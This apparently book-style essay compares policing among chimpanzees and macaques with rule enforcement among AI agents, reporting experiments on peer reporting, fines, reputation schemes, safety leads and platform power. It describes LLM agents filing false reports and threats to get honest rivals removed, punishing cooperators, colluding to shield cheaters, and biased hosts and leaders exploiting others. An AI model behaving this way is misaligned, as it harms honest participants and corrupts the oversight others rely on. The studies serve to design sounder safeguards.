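Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues suggest that arbitrators act out of "community concern", a motivation to keep the group peaceful. If that concern extended to fair treatment, powerful chimpanzees might also punish those that wrong others. But in the food-theft tests mentioned earlier, published by Riedl and colleagues in 2012, even dominant chimpanzees did not punish thefts from others, including their own relatives.

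The two findings are compatible if powerful chimpanzees benefit from order more than from fairness. A theft that starts no fight takes nothing from a dominant bystander, but a fight might spread to the bystander, drive away mates or allies, or upset the relationships that support its rank. Breaking up a fight can also protect a thief, which may keep the food its victim was fighting to recover.

This explanation is tentative because nobody has tested the same animals in both situations. The theft experiment also used an unfamiliar device, whereas the zoo arbitrators were responding to ordinary fights. Even so, stopping fights is not evidence that an animal will enforce rules on behalf of others. The weaker members of a group benefit from a powerful arbitrator mainly when its interest in peace coincides with theirs.

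### Conditions for policing by the powerful

For policing to work, power must be concentrated and accepted. Two of the females that keepers added at Gossau quickly rose to high rank but never policed, perhaps because the group did not yet recognise their authority. In one of the seven rhesus groups, families had recently overthrown each other twice. The most active policers in that group were neither the highest-ranking nor the most powerful animals, and the group had more injuries than any of the other six.

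Enforcers must be able to intervene with little harm to themselves. Low-ranking rhesus macaques faced more severe retaliation the more often they intervened impartially. Weaker animals would therefore have little reason to take over policing if strong ones did not provide it.

An enforcer must benefit from stability, and power alone doesn't guarantee this. *Removal of a trauma-inflicting alpha matriline from a group of rhesus macaques* (Judge, de Waal and Paul, 1994) describes a group in which the top-ranking family was inflicting serious wounds. Removing the animals responsible effectively controlled the injuries.

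The main weakness of this system is that it depends on a few individuals. At Yerkes, removing three of the 84 animals made fights rougher within hours, even though the top female was still there. How much a group depends on its top male varies. In three of the rhesus groups, he did up to a third of the policing, while in others two to five animals together did 35% to 45%. Because the removals lasted only ten hours, they cannot show whether a successor would eventually appear. At Gossau, the young male began to police only as he took over the top rank, and the male he displaced continued to police.

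## Who enforces norms among AI agents, and how enforcement is misused

Among macaques, a few strong animals do most of the effective policing without being appointed. In a group of AI agents, the people who build the system decide who can enforce its rules. They can let agents report, rate or fine each other (*peer enforcement*), or appoint one agent to oversee the rest. They can also leave enforcement to the platform, the organisation that runs the shared environment and can block actions or remove accounts. Each choice gives somebody power over others. An agent that can get a cheat removed may be able to get an honest competitor removed in the same way.

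### Agents that report each other

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested peer enforcement in three simulated settings, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

- *Social media marketing.* Between 16 and 64 agents each wrote posts advertising a product. In every round, 64 simulated users voted for their favourite post, and an agent's reward was its number of votes. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, banned deceptive claims, among other things.
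- *Chatbot competition.* The same numbers of agents met in random pairs and answered the same request. Five simulated users chose the better answer. The rules, adapted from OpenAI's policies, banned harmful content and deception.
- *Fishery.* Between 4 and 20 agents shared a lake that held 3,000 fish, and each could catch up to 100 per round. The lake could sustain a total catch of about 225 per round, so twenty agents taking the maximum would empty it in the second round. The rules came from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

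Any agent could report another by naming it and giving a reason. Under the simplest rule, the platform removed every reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run. The other agents could see who had been removed but not who had made the report.

Half the agents in each population were meant to be good and half bad. Ye and Steinhardt created some of the bad agents by fine-tuning (further training) a finished model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The good agents in these runs had the same amount of extra training on good advice and secure code.

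Other bad agents had no such training but received one of three prompts. The mildest told them to win at all costs, another hinted that they could use the enforcement system to get rid of competitors, and the bluntest told them to invent reasons for reporting others. All agents, good and bad, also received the rules of their setting.

### False reports against competitors

The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, and they also misused the reporting system. In the marketing and chatbot settings, a much larger share of their reports was false. As a result, the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained these agents to make false reports or suggested that they do so. One wrote that it was reporting a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few urged other agents to report a third agent, or threatened competitors.

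In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. A marketing agent gains by removing any competitor, because an honest rival can take as many votes as a dishonest one. In the fishery, an agent that takes 90 fish harms the others more than one that takes 10, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report rule-breakers. This matches the first condition for policing in insects, which is that the police gain when the cheat fails.

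Both incentives and what agents could see may have affected how accurate their reports were. Every fishing agent could see what all the others had caught, whereas a marketing agent saw only the 4 to 16 most popular posts, so accurate reports were easier to make in the fishery. Fishing agents had some reason to lie too, because removing a moderate fisher would have left more fish for everyone else. The experiment did not separate the effects of information and incentives.

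Agents prompted only to win at all costs made modestly more false reports than good agents in the marketing and chatbot settings. In the fishery, they made far more than the fine-tuned agents did, and most of the population was gone within three rounds. The incentive to report real offenders did not stop these agents from making false reports.

Adding competitors did not clearly change the rate of false reports, but more training on bad data increased it. Fine-tuned versions of a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings. Unlike the tree wasps that may police out of rivalry, these agents used enforcement against competitors that had kept the rules.

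### Five ways to handle a report

The simplest rule fails because a report costs nothing and always works. Ye and Steinhardt compared it with four alternatives that use a small, cheap language model as a checker. The checker reads the rules, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's last three rounds of actions, then decides whether the report is valid. The five mechanisms were:

- *Naive:* remove every reported agent.
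- *Checked:* check every report and remove the accused agent if the report is valid.
- *Backfire:* do the same, but remove the reporter if the report is invalid.
- *RepVote:* give each reporter a reputation, and check an accusation only when the reputations of those making it add up to a threshold.
- *EscRepVote:* do the same, but make each false report more damaging to the reporter's reputation than the one before.

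In RepVote, a reporter with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reputation of

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, which is also the threshold, so a single report from it triggers a check. After two valid and two false reports, its reputation falls to (2 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 2) = 4/7, or about 0.57, and a single report from it no longer triggers a check.

An agent can keep up its reputation under RepVote by mixing honest reports with false ones. If it files equal numbers of each, its reputation never falls below 1/2. EscRepVote prevents this by counting the first false report as *k*, the second as 2*k*, the third as 3*k* and so on:

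(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

With *k* = 3, two valid and two false reports give (2 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 3 + 6) = 4/14, or 0.29. It now takes three reports from agents with this reputation to trigger a check. The table also includes an intermediate version in which every false report counts as 3:

| Reporter's record | RepVote | Every false report counts as 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
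| No reports | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 valid, 2 false | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 10 valid, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Escalation can also lower an honest agent's reputation over time, though this would hardly show in 15 rounds. Suppose the checker rejects one in ten of the agent's reports. After 20 reports, its reputation is still 0.67, but after 100 it has fallen to 0.36, even though the agent is just as reliable. A long-running platform would need to let old mistakes expire. It would also have to stop agents from returning under new names, since a new account starts at 0.67 whatever its operator did before.

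### How the five mechanisms performed

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing how many violators and innocent agents it removed. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A score of 2 means the mechanism removed, on average, twice the share of violators that random removal would have for the same share of innocent agents removed.

| Setting | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
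|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Told to misreport | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
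| Chatbot | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to misreport | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to misreport | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Backfire was the best mechanism when bad agents filed many false reports, because each false report could get its author removed. But it also removed good agents that made an honest mistake or whose valid report the checker rejected. With fine-tuned agents in the chatbot setting, it scored worse than random. Under RepVote and EscRepVote, a false report only reduces the reporter's influence, and a bad agent is removed when others report it.

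EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 rows and never scored below 1.77. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it for a designer who does not know what kind of bad agent to expect. Backfire's average across the table is slightly higher (3.0, compared with 2.8), but EscRepVote avoids severe failures. EscRepVote also needed less checking than Checked in 8 of the 12 rows.

All these scores depend on another language model, GPT-5-mini, which judged afterwards which agents had actually broken the rules. When Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents. GPT-5-mini missed 20% to 24% of the violators that the stronger model found. A report against one of these missed violators counts as false, so some "false" reports may have been correct. This error could affect good and bad reporters alike and is unlikely to explain the large difference between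 them. The two judges may also share some mistakes, since both are OpenAI models.

The experiments also simplify the problem by making every agent either good or bad and preventing removed agents from returning. No agent tried to fool the checker with carefully worded posts, though a determined operator probably would. The results show that unprotected reporting is easy to abuse, but not that EscRepVote would withstand an adversary who had studied it.

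### Fines for cooperators and punishers

When agents can fine each other directly, nobody checks whether the target deserves the fine. In Teo's public goods games, the three smaller Qwen models punished players more for contributing more. Each extra token a player contributed increased its punishment by 0.62 units from the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 from the 7-billion model and 0.41 from the 14-billion model. With the 32-billion model, each extra token reduced punishment by 0.25 units.

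People sometimes punish cooperators in retaliation for earlier punishment, but Teo found little sign of this in the agents. How much an agent was punished in one round was almost unrelated to how much it punished others in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. The fines were anonymous, so an agent could not target whoever had fined it. Two of the three models already punished cooperators in the first round, before anyone had paid a fine.

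Competition also explains the pattern poorly, because high contributors end each round with the fewest tokens, so an agent trying to get ahead would have more reason to fine low contributors. Teo suggests that the agents simply pick out the most conspicuous player. The pattern also changed when the prompt called the fine a "fee" or a "deduction", and Teo treats the finding as needing replication.

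In an earlier experiment, agents punished those who tried to stop cheating. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024), seven copies of GPT-4 took a test worth about 50 points. An agent could cheat to gain about 30 more, but everyone would find out when the scores were announced. In the discussion afterward, any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. Cheating therefore lowered an agent's expected score once the chance of punishment by one other agent exceeded one in three.

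The prompts gave each agent a level of boldness and vengefulness, and punishment was most common when both were high. Horiguchi and colleagues ran this version ten times. In two runs, almost every agent cheated, and agents that punished a cheat were punished in turn. The other agents judged that punishing cheats disrupted order when everyone cheated. In two more runs, a cheat punished an honest agent after it had punished another cheat. In their written reasoning, the cheats described this as protecting agents that used the same strategy.

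An agent that gave up points to punish a cheat and was then punished itself lost 110 points, more than twice the average test score. In the two runs where almost everyone cheated, enforcement therefore protected cheating. This is a small example of Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. The evidence comes from a few runs with an old model, and Anagnou and Salge note that the experimenters chose what the agents stood to gain or lose. In another version of the experiment, successful agents passed on short descriptions of their personalities. Some populations quickly eliminated cheats, but another kept many.

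Peers can also enforce cooperation without fines. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), 12 agents played the four-player public goods game for 20 rounds, with 10 tokens each per round. After each round, agents rated their group members. A bad rating weakened the tie between two agents four times as much as an equally strong good rating strengthened it, and agents with weak ties were less likely to play together again.

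The four small models in this experiment identified free-riders well. They gave lower ratings to agents that contributed less than the rest of their group, and those agents lost ties. But this barely changed what they gave in the next round. Letting groups talk before contributing produced an additional correction almost six times as large. Fewer than 1% of agents ever lost enough ties to be excluded, so the ratings rarely led to a serious loss.

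Agents may not choose peer punishment when they write the rules themselves. According to *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules in 30 runs across three settings and never proposed that one agent should give up some of its own resources to punish another. They proposed many penalties, all to be imposed by an overseer or the simulation itself. This avoids the problem of which agent should make that sacrifice, but it requires an overseer that the agents can trust.

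### Warnings on Moltbook

On Moltbook, agents can respond to bad behaviour with a critical reply or a downvote. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by agents using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. They classed 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt another agent to act, because they contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to". Replies to these posts were more likely to warn or object than replies to other posts. Insults were rare in both groups.

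Manik and Wang interpret this as selective social regulation, but their method cannot distinguish a serious objection from a passing remark. It classed any post containing even one listed word as an instruction, and it could class a reply as enforcement because of words such as "unsafe" or "risky". A post about computer security is likely to contain commands and attract comments about risk, whether or not anyone is trying to enforce a norm. The data also do not show whether any agent carried out an instruction or decided against it because of a warning.

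The larger study by Zerhoudi and colleagues gives reasons to doubt that such replies have much effect. In it, 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads, so there is little sign that they took in what others told them. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. On average, comments directly under a post shared only 3.2% of their vocabulary with it. An automatic classifier found disagreement in 0.01% of the relations between comments and posts.

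These findings are compatible with Manik and Wang's. Warnings can be more common under instructions than under other posts and still be too rare, or too widely ignored, to influence the agents that post the instructions. Warnings might still help another agent that reads the thread before acting, but neither study measured this. Losing reputation was not much of a threat either, since an agent's karma was almost unrelated to how much it took part, and agents with negative karma attracted more comments than average.

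The platform had far more influence. When Moltbook introduced rate limits and content filters, behaviour changed immediately. Agents ignored advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic until Moltbook made it an explicit step in their regular checklist. But Moltbook left some harmful content up, including login credentials and descriptions of cyberattacks, and other agents did not get it removed.

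### Appointing a safety lead

Enforcement can also fail when nobody cheats, because each agent assumes a problem is someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and shared a goal.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. Agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between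 catching more cases and saving money.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, teams built a news recommender and had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A model's results on one task therefore did not reliably predict how its teams would behave on another.

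Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions focused on safety. A group chat helped two models somewhat on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system's safety and requiring them to take concerns to the manager were also not enough.

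Making one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a lead with a document of safety requirements that the manager wrote before work began. The document alone helped less consistently. On ten consulting tasks, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command had a similar effect with Opus 4.1, the model for which the gap was clearest.

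To find out why, a language model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, before and after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours:

| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
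|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The adjustment removes most of the single agent's advantage, as we would expect if teams did worse because nobody checked the whole program. It also removes most of the safety lead's effect. The document's effect hardly changes, which suggests that the document made the programmers more cautious without making them check more. Srinivasan and colleagues call the underlying problem *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

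The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that a lead helps. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic. No agent was trying to cheat, so the experiments did not test whether a lead could control an agent that tried to.

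### Whether the enforcer gains from order

One condition for policing in primates is that the enforcer can intervene at little risk to itself. A safety lead and a platform both meet it, since the first only has to edit a file and the second only has to block a request. Unlike a powerful macaque, neither needs the group's acceptance. A platform, for example, keeps control of its software whatever the agents think of it.

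An enforcer must also gain from order. The lead in the sepsis task worked towards a safe program only because its instructions required one. That was enough in a team with one operator, which had nothing to gain from setting its agents against each other. In a market where agents serve different operators, a lead appointed by one operator might favour that operator's agents. The lead might also be a copy of the same model as the agents it oversees, and copies of a model generally share its flaws.

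A platform benefits from order if cheating drives customers away, but it may also benefit from activity of any kind. Moltbook told agents in its instructions that "communities need participation to thrive", and agents there wrote more than a million posts, most of which received no comments. The conflict of interest is greater if the platform has its own agents. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues programmed the host of their simulated town to favour its own agents, the host could convict innocent competitors because it controlled the log and the judging.

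### Holding the enforcer to account

If agents can leave, a bad enforcer may lose the members it depends on. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, worked out when that threat is strong enough. In their model, *m* agents share a fixed cost *K* per round, and one of them, the leader, makes decisions for the rest. Each pays *K*/*m*. If a member leaves, the leader's own share rises by

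*K*/(*m* − 1) − *K*/*m* = *K*/(*m*(*m* − 1)).

With a cost of 20, losing a member reduces the leader's payoff by 1.67 per round in a group of four but only 0.05 in a group of twenty. The leader's gain from exploiting a member does not shrink in the same way, so leaders of larger groups have less reason to treat any one member well.

Suppose that exploiting a member for one round earns the leader *d*, that the victim then leaves with probability *a*, and that each round has a probability δ of being followed by another. The leader does at least as well by behaving honestly if

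*a* × δ/(1 − δ) × *K*/(*m*(*m* − 1)) ≥ *d*.

With *K* = 20, *d* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, this holds for groups of up to ten. If members can leave only every five rounds, the limit falls to four. The calculation assumes that members leave one at a time and nobody replaces them. Replacements would weaken the threat of leaving, while a mass departure could discipline the leader of a much larger group.

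Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also ran ten simulations in which 30 agents, using two GPT-6 models, could lead a group, join one or stay independent. Agents moved to larger groups because the fees were lower, but some leaders exploited their members, who then left and formed new groups. The two models were about equally willing to lead, but in identical situations the larger one, Sol, began exploiting members more often than the smaller one, Luna. The most capable model is therefore not necessarily the safest enforcer.

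Losing one agent would hardly affect a platform with tens of thousands, and the agents may be as passive as those under the dishonest host in the simulated town. Accountability would have to come mainly from operators, who can sue or take their business elsewhere as a group, and from records that the platform cannot alter.

Shared checking of actions stopped the dishonest host in that town, but it works only when software can decide whether an action breaks a rule, as it can for punching or stealing. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot judge whether a permitted message is misleading. Rules against deceptive advertising, like those in Ye and Steinhardt's marketing setting, would need a judge that the competing operators trusted.
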